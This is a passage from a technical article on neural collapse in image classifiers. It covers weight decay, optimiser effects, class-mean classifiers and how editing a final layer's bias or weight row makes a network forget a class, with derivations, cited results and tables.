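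Many networks apply ReLU just before the final layer, so no feature can be negative, and two vectors without negative entries cannot be more than 90 degrees apart. Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, proved that when features are restricted in this way and classes are equal in size, the best class means are perpendicular for both cross-entropy and squared error. After centring, these means again form a simplex ETF.

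### Is weight decay necessary?

Class means and weights can in principle align without weight decay or any limit on their lengths. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021) show in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* that gradient flow on cross-entropy finds collapsed solutions without either. They attribute collapse to the combination of gradient descent and cross-entropy. The loss has no minimum at finite lengths in this case, so the lengths keep growing and only the directions settle.

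The balance calculation helps to explain this. Take gradient flow with the same weight decay $\lambda$ on $W$ and $H$, and follow the imbalance $D = W^\top W - HH^\top$ over time. The terms that come from the loss cancel, as they did before, and what remains is

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -2\lambda D.$$

Weight decay makes the imbalance $D$ shrink exponentially. Without weight decay, $D$ keeps its starting value, but if $W$ and $H$ grow without limit, $D$ becomes ever smaller relative to them, and their directions can still come into balance.

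On data that a linear classifier can separate, gradient descent also tends towards the classifier with the widest margin. The margin is the gap between the correct logit and the largest incorrect one, relative to the size of the weights. Zhu and colleagues point out that Adam and some other optimisers do not have this tendency in general.

All of these theorems on collapse assume equally large classes and at least $K-1$ feature dimensions, though some proofs require one or two more. Unequal classes, or too many classes for the number of feature dimensions, lead to other arrangements. The theorems also require either a penalty on the lengths or an optimiser that favours wide margins without one. Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, from the opening experiment, was trained with weight decay on ten equally large classes and has 512 features.

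### Proofs for whole networks

*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof of collapse in a deep network trained end to end by gradient descent. The proof covers networks trained with squared error that end in at least two linear layers with no nonlinearity between them. Balance here relates the weight matrices of neighbouring linear layers, instead of the final layer and the features.

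Balance and a good fit to the training data together produce tight classes, meaning that the features within each class are nearly identical. If the outputs match the labels, all pictures of a class have nearly the same output, so their features can differ only in directions that the final layer ignores. Balance keeps the features out of those directions.

Jacot and colleagues prove that gradient descent with weight decay $\lambda$ meets both requirements in turn. The network first fits the data, in a time that grows with $\log(1/\lambda)$. Its linear layers then become balanced, in a time that grows roughly with $1/\lambda$. Weak weight decay therefore delays collapse much more than it delays the fit, which agrees with the observation that collapse comes late.

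Alignment and even spacing are harder to prove. They require the final weight matrix to stretch all its directions about equally, so that its condition number (the largest stretch divided by the smallest) is close to 1. Balanced linear layers share the stretching between them. If the linear part as a whole has a condition number of 10, each layer has a condition number of about 3.2 when there are two layers and about 1.5 when there are six. Jacot and colleagues can bound the overall condition number near a global minimum and where training is stable at a large learning rate. In experiments with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, adding linear layers at the end brought the class means closer to being perpendicular and equally long, but hardly changed how tightly each class clustered.

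The theorem's assumptions are far from ordinary practice. The first layer must have at least as many neurons as there are training images, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10. The theorem also doesn't cover a standard ResNet-18, because that network has only one linear layer at the end.

Wu and Mondelli show that classes can become tight without balance between the last two layers, but they have no corresponding result for alignment. They study a three-layer network whose first layer is infinitely wide. They train it with squared error in the mean-field regime, where theory describes the neurons by a probability distribution instead of one by one. They show that the classes are tight wherever the loss and its gradient are both small, and that gradient flow reaches such points. Their training includes a term that keeps the neurons spread out, which prevents the last two layers from ever being balanced.

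Súkeník and colleagues' 2025 theorems cover more modern designs, namely residual networks and transformers with layer normalisation, which rescales every feature vector to the same length. With weight decay, equal classes and mild conditions on the training data, the global minima of these networks approach full collapse as the number of blocks grows, for both cross-entropy and squared error. The proof shows that a very deep network of this kind has the same best solutions as a version of the unconstrained features model. This result is so far the best justification for using that model.

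A rough calculation makes the result plausible. Each residual block adds a small change to its input. If a network spreads a transformation of the data over $L$ blocks, each block needs weights of size about $1/L$. The squared weights then add up to $L \times 1/L^2 = 1/L$, so a very deep network can produce almost any features with a very small weight penalty. If each block has two weight matrices, each matrix needs a size of about $1/\sqrt{L}$, and the total no longer shrinks with depth. For that design, the theorem requires weight decay to shrink as depth grows.

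These theorems describe the best possible solutions but don't show whether training finds them. They also concern very deep networks with layer normalisation, while a ResNet-18 has eight residual blocks and uses batch normalisation.

### When fewer directions are cheaper

Depth can also work against alignment. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, extended the unconstrained features model to several layers, each with its own weight decay. They found that with more than two layers and more than two classes, collapse in every layer is no longer the best solution, because solutions that use fewer directions have a lower total loss. According to Wu and Mondelli's summary, the features within each class are still tightly clustered at every global minimum of this deep model, but the class means are not evenly spaced and do not align with the weights.

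The reason is easiest to see with plain linear layers. To stretch one direction by a factor $s$ in total, each of $L$ layers stretches it by $s^{1/L}$, and the squared weights add up to $L s^{2/L}$. In a ten-layer network, this sum is 10 for a direction with $s = 1$ and only about 25 for one with $s = 100$, so weight decay favors stretching existing directions further over adding new ones. A simplex ETF for $K$ classes uses $K-1$ directions. For four classes it is a tetrahedron, which needs three directions, while the square from the earlier comparison separates the classes with two. The square has a higher loss, but in a deep enough network its smaller weight-decay penalty can outweigh that.

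Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended the finding to cross-entropy. They also suggest that collapse still appears so often in experiments because collapsed arrangements are more common in the loss landscape than other critical points, so training is more likely to reach one.

The apparent contradiction between the 2024 and 2025 results by Súkeník and colleagues probably comes mainly from residual connections. In a plain network, every layer must use weights to pass on each direction. A residual block passes its input on unchanged without using weights, so keeping extra directions requires little additional weight.

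### The choice of optimiser

Zhu and colleagues concluded from their experiments that collapse doesn't depend on the training algorithm. Zhao and colleagues tested this much more widely, with about 3,900 training runs on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They found an important exception, which involves how the optimiser applies weight decay.

Coupled weight decay adds $\lambda W$ to the gradient of the loss before the optimiser processes it, while decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights in a separate step. The two are equivalent for plain gradient descent, but they differ for Adam because it divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Adam uses coupled decay, and its variant AdamW uses decoupled decay. SGDW is the decoupled version of SGD.

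The table gives the NC3 distance between weights and class means for a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, where 0 means perfect alignment and 1.41 means none. The first column of numbers comes from one standard set of training settings, and the second from the settings that gave each optimiser its lowest distance.

| Optimiser | Weight decay | Standard settings | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | coupled | 0.35 | 0.13 |
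| SGDW | decoupled | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Adam | coupled | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | decoupled | 0.78 | 0.49 |

SGDW has the best result overall but does badly with standard settings, mostly because its decoupled weight decay is then too weak. SGD normally uses momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. This amplifies coupled decay, which at a momentum of 0.9 acts about ten times as strongly as decoupled decay with the same $\lambda$. SGDW's best run used a weight decay of 0.05, a hundred times the common value of 0.0005.

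Stronger weight decay didn't bring the class means and weights into close alignment under AdamW. The best AdamW run used a weight decay of 5 and still had a distance of 0.49, equivalent to an overall cosine of 0.88. Training for 2,000 epochs instead of 200 hardly changed the alignment either. When Zhao and colleagues moved gradually from AdamW to Adam on MNIST, keeping the total decay fixed, alignment improved steadily and validation accuracy stayed about the same.

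The balance derivation fails for AdamW because it requires the same penalty constant $\lambda_W$ for every weight. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient by a different amount but leaves the decay unchanged. When training converges, each weight in effect has its own penalty constant, so the balance equation no longer holds. These results are compatible with Zhu and colleagues' theorem, since AdamW doesn't minimise the objective in that theorem. The three optimisers in their own experiments all used coupled decay.

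Zhao and colleagues explain the difference through the sum of the weight rows, which must be zero for full collapse. For each image, the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits sum to zero because the probabilities sum to 1. The gradient for each row is its logit's derivative times $h$, so these gradients also sum to zero. Under SGD, the loss therefore never changes the sum of the rows, and only weight decay shrinks it, exponentially fast.

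Rescaling each weight separately destroys this cancellation. In the extreme case, an optimiser uses only the sign of each gradient. With ten classes and collapsed features, each step then moves one weight in a column up and the other nine down by the same amount, so their sum changes by eight times that amount. Zhao and colleagues prove that with decoupled decay the row sum settles at a value above zero. With coupled decay, the $\lambda W$ term can eventually flip the gradient signs, and a suitable schedule of shrinking step sizes brings the sum back to zero. These proofs hold the features fixed in a collapsed arrangement and reduce Adam to sign updates, so the evidence against AdamW in real networks is mainly experimental.

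Removing weight decay also had a large effect. After 2,000 epochs of SGD without it, the NC3 distance was about 0.7, compared with 0.13 after 200 epochs with suitable decay. This is consistent with the result of Ji and colleagues, which concerns the limit of infinite training. In training runs of realistic length, though, weight decay seems necessary for close alignment.

The evidence from larger networks is more limited. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet showed the same gap between Adam and AdamW. Results were less clear for small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, where alignment first improved and then worsened as weight decay increased with both optimisers.

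Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Harun and colleagues (2025) reported that AdamW leads to collapse, with NC3 distances around 0.5, but Zhao and colleagues consider that reading misleading. The earlier reading is understandable, because in AdamW's best run the classes were as tight as in any other optimiser's best run, with an NC1 value of 0.01, and their means were the most evenly spread of all. Only the final layer's weights did not align with the class means.

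## What is a class-mean classifier, and when does it match the learned final layer?

A class-mean classifier is a final layer whose weight rows are set from the class means instead of learned by gradient descent. In a fully collapsed network, the learned rows already point along the centred class means, so swapping one layer for the other should change little. In the networks Zhao and colleagues trained with AdamW, the weights and means were clearly misaligned, so the two layers differ. Whether the layers' predictions also differ depends on the biases and on how tightly each class's features cluster.

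### The nearest mean as a linear rule

The nearest-class-mean rule compares distances, while a final layer computes dot products and adds biases. The expansion used earlier for the four-class example works for any class means, and it shows that the rule is itself a linear classifier:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - \mu_k \rVert^2 = \mu_k \cdot h - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_k \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h \rVert^2.$$

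The last term is the same for every class and drops out. What remains is an ordinary logit, with

$$w_k = \mu_k, \qquad b_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_k \rVert^2.$$

*Distance-Based Image Classification* (Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues, 2013) and *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) both use this expansion. The weights and biases in the second paper are twice as large as those in the first, which makes the softmax more confident but never changes the predicted class.

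The biases matter when the means have different lengths. Take two classes with means $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$, and a picture whose features equal the first mean. Its dot products with the two means are 1 and 3, so without biases the classifier would choose class 2. The biases are $-0.5$ and $-4.5$, which change the logits to 0.5 and $-1.5$, so the classifier chooses class 1.

If all the means have the same length, the biases are equal and one can drop them. Neural collapse gives equal lengths only to the centred means $m_k = \mu_k - \mu_G$. But subtracting $\mu_G$ from every feature vector and every mean leaves all distances unchanged, so an equivalent layer is

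$$w_k = m_k, \qquad b_k = -m_k \cdot \mu_G - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert m_k \rVert^2.$$

Under NC2, the last term is the same for all classes. The rest of the bias corrects for the global mean and is zero if $\mu_G$ is zero.

### The link to discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis, which R. A. Fisher introduced in 1936, leads to the same rule from a statistical model. In its modern form it assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with a different mean for each class but one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all. If the classes are equally common, the most probable class is the one with the highest logit under

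$$w_k = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k, \qquad b_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_k.$$

When the covariance is spherical, $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$, these are the nearest-class-mean weights and biases divided by $\sigma^2$. The nearest mean is therefore the best rule when the classes are equally common, round clouds of the same size. Because of the factor $1/\sigma^2$, the optimal weight rows are longer and the probabilities more confident when the classes are tighter.

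When features vary more in some directions than in others, the best weights generally point away from the class means. Suppose two centred means are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the features of both classes have four times the variance along the first axis as along the second. Discriminant analysis then gives less weight to the noisy first axis, and the first class's weights point along $(0.25, 1)$, 31 degrees away from its mean. If one class is more common than another, discriminant analysis also adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to its bias. If every class has its own covariance, the best boundary is generally curved, so no linear final layer can reproduce it.

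Mensink and colleagues point out that removing the class-mean classifier's restrictions on the weights and biases gives multi-class logistic regression, which is what a network's final layer performs when it trains with cross-entropy. The learned layer can therefore copy the class-mean classifier exactly, but it can also learn different weights and biases if they lower the loss.

### From collapse to the nearest mean

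NC1 to NC3 fix the direction of every weight row but leave the biases open, so deriving NC4 takes one more ingredient. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan and colleagues take it from Webb and Lowe (1990), who found the best final layer for squared error when the features are fixed:

$$W = \tfrac{1}{K} M \Sigma_T^{\dagger}, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1} - W\mu_G.$$

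Here $M$ has the centred means as its rows, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and $\Sigma_T = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B$ is the total covariance of the features. The weights are close to those of discriminant analysis, which uses the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ in place of $\Sigma_T$.

Under NC1, $\Sigma_W$ is zero, so $\Sigma_T$ equals $\Sigma_B = \frac{1}{K}M^\top M$. Under NC2, this matrix stretches every direction in which the means differ by the same amount. Its pseudo-inverse therefore only rescales the means, and $W = \alpha M$ for some positive number $\alpha$, which is NC3. The logit of class $k$ is then

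$$z_k = \alpha\, m_k \cdot (h - \mu_G) + \tfrac{1}{K}.$$

Under NC2, the class means are all the same distance from $\mu_G$, so the mean nearest to $h$ is again the one with the largest dot product, $m_k \cdot (h - \mu_G)$. The class with the highest logit is therefore the class with the nearest mean, for every $h$.

With cross-entropy, Papyan and colleagues reach the same conclusion by assuming that the final layer is the one with the widest margin. In Zhu and colleagues' unconstrained features model, the condition on the biases holds automatically because, at the best solution, the class means sum to zero and all the biases are equal.

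The two rules can agree on the training pictures under much weaker conditions. If the final layer classifies every training picture correctly, and each picture's features are closer to their own class mean than to any other, both rules give the right answer for all of them. This requires neither evenly spaced means nor aligned weights, which helps to explain why Zhao and colleagues found NC4 in networks without the other properties. The full derivation matters for features that lie away from the means, as those of test pictures often do.

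### Two classes with unequal spread

The nearest-class-mean rule and the learned final layer can disagree when classes have not collapsed. For example, suppose each feature vector is a single number. Class A has training pictures at $-0.5$, 0 and 0.5, and class B has them at 1.8, 4 and 6.2. The class means are 0 and 4, so the nearest-class-mean rule puts its boundary at 2 and assigns the class B picture at 1.8 to class A.

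A learned final layer can put the boundary anywhere between 0.5 and 1.8 and classify all six pictures correctly. A boundary at 1.15 gives the widest margin, and the layer can produce it with, for example, weights $-1$ and 1 and biases 1.15 and $-1.15$. The two rules then disagree about any new picture between 1.15 and 2. The learned layer is probably right about most of these, since even a picture at 1.15 is more than twice as far from class A's mean as any class A training picture.

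The weights in this example are perfectly aligned with the centred means, which are $-2$ and 2. NC2 also holds, as it always does with two classes. Only NC1 fails, and the two classifiers disagree entirely because of the biases.

If both classes shrink until every picture is ten times closer to its mean, the widest-margin boundary moves to 1.915 and the zone of disagreement becomes a tenth as wide. The zone is also far from any training picture, since the closest ones are now at 0.05 and 3.78. As the classes collapse to their means, the learned boundary approaches the midpoint between them.

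### Why people built classifiers from means

Class-mean classifiers are older than the discovery of neural collapse. Mensink and colleagues wanted to add new classes with almost no computation. They described photographs by hand-designed features, learned one linear map for all classes, and assigned each photograph to the nearest class mean after applying the map. To add a class, they only had to average the features of its photographs. On the 1,000 classes of the 2010 ImageNet challenge, this worked about as well as linear classifiers that needed separate training for each class. A map learned on those classes also gave competitive results on a collection of about 10,000 classes.

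They also tested the formula for the bias, using a version of their method that learned a separate bias for each class. The learned biases correlated strongly with minus half the squared length of the mapped class mean. Replacing them with the formula's values lowered the error slightly, from 39.2% to 39.0%.

Snell and colleagues trained a neural network for the nearest-class-mean rule, with no separate final layer to learn. Each training step picks some classes at random and averages the features of a few pictures from each. It then applies the cross-entropy loss to other pictures of those classes, using the negative squared distances to the averages as logits. On five classes not used in training, the network classified 49.42% of pictures correctly with one labelled example per class and 68.20% with five, where guessing would give 20%. A few labelled pictures can therefore be enough for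 a useful weight row.

Another reason to use class means is that they can be recomputed when the features change. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) studied networks that learn new classes in stages, so the earlier layers keep changing. A learned weight row doesn't update automatically with them, so it can end up pointing in the wrong direction for its class. iCaRL stores a few pictures of each class, chosen so that their average is close to the full class mean, and recomputes the mean from them. It scales all features and means to length 1, so it needs no biases. Gao and colleagues later used class-mean classifiers for unlearning because the weights are tied to the features in this way.

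Researchers have also applied neural collapse in reverse, by fixing the final layer's weights and training the earlier layers so that the class means move to match them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, using a randomly oriented simplex ETF as the final layer. Zhu and colleagues had already tried a fixed simplex ETF, and other groups had fixed the final layer in different regular patterns without losing accuracy. Yang and colleagues added a proof that, in a model with free features of limited length, the optimal features align with the fixed rows even when some classes have far more pictures than others. Such a layer becomes a class-mean classifier only at the end of training, when the class means have reached its rows.

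### Weights from a moving average

A fixed simplex ETF needs at least $K-1$ feature dimensions. With fewer, some classes must be closer together than others, so it matters which class gets which classifier row. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) avoid fixing this assignment in advance by letting the rows follow the class means throughout training. They call this a class-mean features (CMF) classifier.

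Averaging the features of the whole training set after every step would take far too long, so they update the rows from each small batch of pictures:

$$W^{(t+1)} = \beta\, W^{(t)} + (1-\beta)\, \bar{H}^{(t)}.$$

The rows of $\bar{H}^{(t)}$ are the class means within batch $t$, and $\beta$ is 0.9. Each new batch therefore contributes 10% of the updated weights, and the latest seven batches together contribute about half. Averaging over batches reduces the noise in the class means, since a batch of 128 pictures from 100 classes would contain only one or two of each class. Old features also fade from the average as the earlier layers change.

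Gradient descent doesn't have to train the final layer of a class-mean classifier, which matters mainly when there are many classes. On a face dataset with 10,000 identities, a final layer on 512 features has 5.12 million weights, and the CMF classifier cut the trainable parameters of a ResNet-18 by 30.91%. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the saving would be about 0.05%. The finished network still has to store a row of weights for each class.

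Jiang and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-100 with the CMF classifier were about as accurate as networks with a learned final layer. They also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, where it reached 98.00% accuracy with CMF and 97.00% with a learned layer that started from random weights. On STL-10, a related dataset that they didn't use for fine-tuning, the accuracies were 90.67% and 87.42%. They attribute this larger gain to keeping weights and means aligned from the start, which preserves more of what the network learned in pretraining. The one-point difference on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence because they reported the best test accuracy at any point during fine-tuning.

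### How well the rules match on ordinary networks

These methods all design or train the network around the class means. Gao and colleagues provide a comparison for networks with ordinary learned final layers, before any unlearning. The table shows test accuracy on the classes to be kept, averaged over different choices of the single class to remove. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

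| Dataset | Network | Learned final layer | Nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.98% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 74.61% | 74.40% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 65.27% | 64.65% |

The difference is negligible on CIFAR-10 and only 0.62 percentage points on Tiny-ImageNet. On the classes chosen for removal, the nearest-class-mean rule was slightly more accurate than the learned final layer on the two harder datasets, with 75.00% against 74.40% on CIFAR-100 and 60.00% against 58.80% on Tiny-ImageNet. Each gap is about three test images across five classes, too few to show that either rule is better.

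Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the two rules give the same answer for each picture, because they could be right about different ones. From the accuracies alone, we can conclude only that both rules are right on at least 88% of CIFAR-10 pictures, 49% of CIFAR-100 pictures and 30% of Tiny-ImageNet pictures. The real overlap is probably much larger, since Papyan and colleagues compared the two rules picture by picture and found that they rarely disagreed late in training.

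For these networks, the learned final layer is barely more accurate than a class-mean classifier. Anyone with the earlier layers and some labelled pictures of every class can therefore build a replacement that is about as accurate, without gradient descent.

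## How can changing only the final layer bring forget accuracy to zero?

The opening experiment trained all the weights and biases of the final layer, but changing a single number is enough. The bias of a class adds the same amount to its logit for every picture. If the bias is low enough, some other class always has a higher logit.

### Lowering one bias

Write $f$ for the class to be forgotten and subtract a constant $\beta$ from its bias. Only one logit changes:

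$$z'_f(x) = z_f(x) - \beta, \qquad z'_k(x) = z_k(x) \quad \text{for } k \neq f.$$

For each test picture of class $f$, the margin is $z_f$ minus the highest other logit. If $\beta$ is larger than the largest of these margins, the network no longer assigns any of the pictures to class $f$, and forget accuracy is zero.

If the network correctly classified a picture from a retained class $y$ before the edit, $z_y$ was the highest logit. The edit lowers only $z_f$, so $z_y$ is still the highest and the picture is still classified correctly. Retain accuracy therefore cannot fall. It rises if the network previously mistook some retained pictures for class $f$ and ranked the right class second.

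The proof uses only the logits, so it holds for any classifier, whether or not neural collapse has occurred. It also covers forgetting several classes at once, if $\beta$ is larger than the greatest amount by which any forget-class logit exceeds the highest retained-class logit for the same input.

Zheng and colleagues call this edit BiasShift and tested it on a ResNet-18, subtracting constants between 10 and 25. Forget accuracy fell to 0.00% in all six settings:

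| Dataset | Classes removed | Forget accuracy before | Retain accuracy before | Retain accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.20% | 95.53% | 96.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 92.70% | 96.20% | 97.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 76.00% | 76.49% | 76.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 70.33% | 77.41% | 77.73% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1 | 52.00% | 65.18% | 65.26% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 3 | 52.66% | 65.06% | 65.42% |

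(The paper prints different starting values for three classes of CIFAR-100 in another table, apparently by mistake.)

Retain accuracy rose every time, which is consistent with the proof. The gain of 0.61 points in the first row corresponds to about 55 of the 9,000 retained test pictures. The network had mistaken these pictures for the removed class and ranked the correct class second.

BiasShift comes close to the retrained reference on the usual measures and is much faster. Both have zero forget accuracy. With one CIFAR-10 class removed, BiasShift had higher retain accuracy, at 96.14% against 95.67%. In the other five settings, its retain accuracy was between 0.01 and 1.31 points lower. Removing the one CIFAR-10 class took 1,972 seconds by retraining and 0.018 seconds with BiasShift. Zheng and colleagues present BiasShift as a warning about the usual measures and don't recommend it as an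 unlearning method. It is also easy to detect, since anyone who can read the biases will notice that one is about 15 below the rest.

Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *UnAct*, used a similar edit to check their evaluation. They set the class's weight row to zero and its bias to $-10{,}000$. The edited model was as close to the retrained reference as any unlearning method they tested, but a probe could still detect the class in the features.

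### How large must the cut be?

In the four-class example, let class 4 be the one to forget. Its pictures have features $\mu_4$ and logits

$$\left(-\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, 1\right).$$

On its own pictures, class 4 leads by $4/3$, so its bias must fall by more than $4/3$. Lowering the bias by 2 makes its logit $-1$ on those pictures, below the other three. On a picture of class 1, the logits change from $(1, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$ to $(1, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac73)$, so class 1 still has the highest logit.

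The other three classes now tie exactly for each forget picture. In a real network, small differences between their logits decide which class each picture is assigned to.

Longer weight rows need a larger cut. If a collapsed network with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the correct logit leads by $\log(0.999 \times 9 / 0.001)$, or about 9.1. Zheng and colleagues used a cut of 15 on CIFAR-10, which fits this estimate well because the cut must exceed the largest lead on any test image.

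### Does ordinary training lower the bias too?

Zheng and colleagues argue that training without a class also pushes its bias down. The loss has the same slope with respect to a bias as with respect to the logit it is part of. If no picture of class $f$ is in the training data, $f$ is never the correct class, so this slope is always $p_f$, and each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

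$$b_f \leftarrow b_f - \eta\, p_f.$$

Since $p_f$ is always positive, the bias can only go down under plain gradient descent, and it falls more slowly as $p_f$ gets smaller. Weight decay and other optimisers can change how the bias moves.

As predicted, both the retrained network and a network fine-tuned on the retain set ended up with lower biases for the missing classes on CIFAR-10. With one class missing, the published scores imply that its bias was below the average retained bias by about 0.16 after retraining and 0.07 after fine-tuning. Even the larger gap reduces the odds of the class by a factor of only 1.17, so the lower bias can't be the main reason both networks had zero forget accuracy.

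The weight row probably matters more. A training step on a retained picture $x$ also subtracts $\eta\, p_f\, h(x)$ from $w_f$. On some other picture $x'$, the logit of class $f$ therefore changes by

$$-\eta\, p_f \big(1 + h(x) \cdot h(x')\big).$$

The 1 comes from the bias, and the dot product comes from the weights. Zheng and colleagues point out that the gradient for the weights has no fixed sign in general. But in a ResNet-18, the final layer receives averages of ReLU outputs, as Muizz and colleagues describe, and these are never negative. Training on the retain set therefore lowers each weight of the missing class or leaves it unchanged. If the dot products are well above 1, the weights cause most of the drop.

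The four-class example shows what happens when the features have no such common part. Keep the features fixed, leave class 4 out, and train the final layer to its optimum with weight decay $\lambda$ on the weights and biases. Let $r$ be the probability that the trained layer gives class 4 on a retained picture. Setting the gradients to zero gives

$$\lambda w_4 = -\tfrac{r}{3}(\mu_1 + \mu_2 + \mu_3) = \tfrac{r}{3}\mu_4, \qquad \lambda b_4 = -r.$$

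The row of the missing class still points towards its own mean, because the retained means sum to $-\mu_4$. Only the bias stops the layer from predicting the class. On a class 4 picture, the class 4 logit is $-\tfrac{2r}{3\lambda}$ and each of the others is $\tfrac{2r}{9\lambda}$, so forget accuracy is zero. Without biases, the logits would be $\tfrac{r}{3\lambda}$ and $-\tfrac{r}{9\lambda}$, and the layer would still classify every class 4 picture correctly, even though its training data contained none.

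In a real network, the global mean $\mu_G$ can act as the bias. It is part of every feature vector, so each training step on a retained image subtracts some of it from $w_f$, which lowers the logit of class $f$ on nearly every image.

### Turning the weight row around

One can also flip the sign of the weight row instead of lowering the bias. In the example, this changes $w_4$ from $\mu_4$ to $-\mu_4$. The pictures of class 4 then have a logit of $-1$ for their own class and $-1/3$ for each of the others, so forget accuracy is again zero.

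This time the margins of the retained classes shrink. The mean of class 1 has a dot product of $-1/3$ with $\mu_4$ and therefore $+1/3$ with the reversed row, so its lead over class 4 falls from $4/3$ to $2/3$.

That is harmless for fully collapsed pictures, but it can misclassify others. The feature vector $(0.9, 0.3, -0.2)$ from earlier had logits of 0.58, 0.46, $-0.23$ and $-0.81$, so the network assigned it to class 1. After the reversal, the last logit is $+0.81$ and the network assigns the picture to class 4, the class the edit was meant to remove. Lowering the bias instead would never move a picture into class 4.

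How far the row has to turn depends on the number of classes. Suppose the new row is $a\mu_f$ for some number $a$, and the other rows equal their class means. The forget pictures are no longer classified as $f$ when $a$ is below $-1/(K-1)$, and the collapsed retained pictures keep their correct classes as long as $a$ is above $-(K-1)$. With four classes, any $a$ between $-3$ and $-1/3$ meets both conditions. Setting the row to zero isn't enough, because it gives the forget pictures a logit of 0 for class $f$, which is still higher than their logit of $-1/3$ for each other class. This is why the edit by Muizz and colleagues needs a very low bias as well as a row of zeros.

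With two classes, $a$ would have to be both below $-1$ and above $-1$, so no value of $a$ works. The means are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, so reversing the second row makes it identical to the first, and the two classes tie on every picture. Lowering the forget class's bias still works, and assigns every picture to the remaining class.

### Which edit does NegGrad find?

Gao and colleagues asked what happens when an unlearning method chooses the new weights. Their Proposition 1 concerns the objective of NegGrad+, which they call NegGrad there. The features are fully collapsed and stay fixed, so each class is a single vector, and the class means form a simplex ETF. There are no biases. With means of length 1, the objective in the proof is

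$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq f} \ell(W\mu_i, i) \;-\; \ell(W\mu_f, f) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. According to the proposition, the forget row turns against its own mean, $w_f = -(1-\gamma)\mu_f$, and each retained row becomes proportional to $\alpha\mu_j + \beta\mu_f$, with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ all between 0 and 1. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the bias cut above.)

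To derive this, assume that the solution treats all retained classes alike. On a retained picture, let $p$ be the probability of the correct class, $q$ that of each other retained class and $r$ that of the forgotten class. On a forget picture, let $s$ be the probability of the forgotten class and $t$ that of each retained class. Setting the gradients to zero, and using the fact that the means sum to zero, gives

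$$\lambda w_f = -\Big(1 - s - \frac{r}{K-1}\Big)\mu_f,$$

$$\lambda w_j = \frac{1-p+q}{K-1}\,\mu_j + \Big(t + \frac{q}{K-1}\Big)\mu_f.$$

So the shape in the proposition is right. The forget row lies along its own mean, apparently reversed, and each retained row picks up some of the forgotten mean. The printed proof has several slips, though:

- The coefficient of $\mu_j$ contains $1+p-q$ where it should contain $1-p+q$. For a class that the layer classifies with near certainty, this gives about 2 instead of about 0.
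- Two different logits share the letter $c$, namely the forgotten class's logit on retained pictures and its logit on its own pictures. The second is $-(K-1)$ times the first.
- The last step drops the factor $1/\lambda$. The reversed row can therefore be much longer than the mean, and $1-\gamma$ does not give its length.
- The proof concludes that $\gamma = s + \frac{r}{K-1}$ is below 1 because both terms are. That doesn't follow, since 0.8 and 0.3 are both below 1 and their sum is not.

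The last gap matters most, because the row is reversed only if $\gamma$ is below 1. A short argument closes it. Write $w_j = \alpha\mu_j + \beta\mu_f$, now with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ including the factor $1/\lambda$. Subtracting the two coefficients gives

$$(K-1)\lambda(\beta - \alpha) = p - s.$$

Let $K \geq 3$, and suppose for contradiction that $\alpha \geq \beta$. On a retained picture, the correct logit exceeds every other logit by at least $\frac{K}{K-1}(\alpha-\beta)$. On a forget picture, the forgotten class's logit exceeds the others by $\frac{K}{K-1}(\alpha - (K-1)\beta)$, which is less. So $s$ is smaller than $p$, and the equation gives $\beta > \alpha$, a contradiction. Hence $\beta > \alpha$. The weight rows sum to zero, so $w_f = -((K-1)\beta - \alpha)\mu_f$. The bracket is positive, so the forget row points opposite to $\mu_f$.

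But $\beta > \alpha$ also makes the solution useless as a classifier. On a retained picture, the correct logit minus the forgotten class's logit is $\frac{K}{K-1}(\alpha-\beta)$, which is now negative, so the layer assigns every retained picture to the forgotten class.

The trouble comes from the objective, which gives the forgotten class a weight of 1 and splits another weight of 1 equally among the $K-1$ retained classes. The forgotten class therefore counts $K-1$ times as much as any other, which makes its reversed row very long. Because this row points along $-\mu_f$, it gives inputs from every retained class a high logit for the forgotten class.

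If all classes count equally, the second term gets the factor $\frac{1}{K-1}$, and the equation becomes

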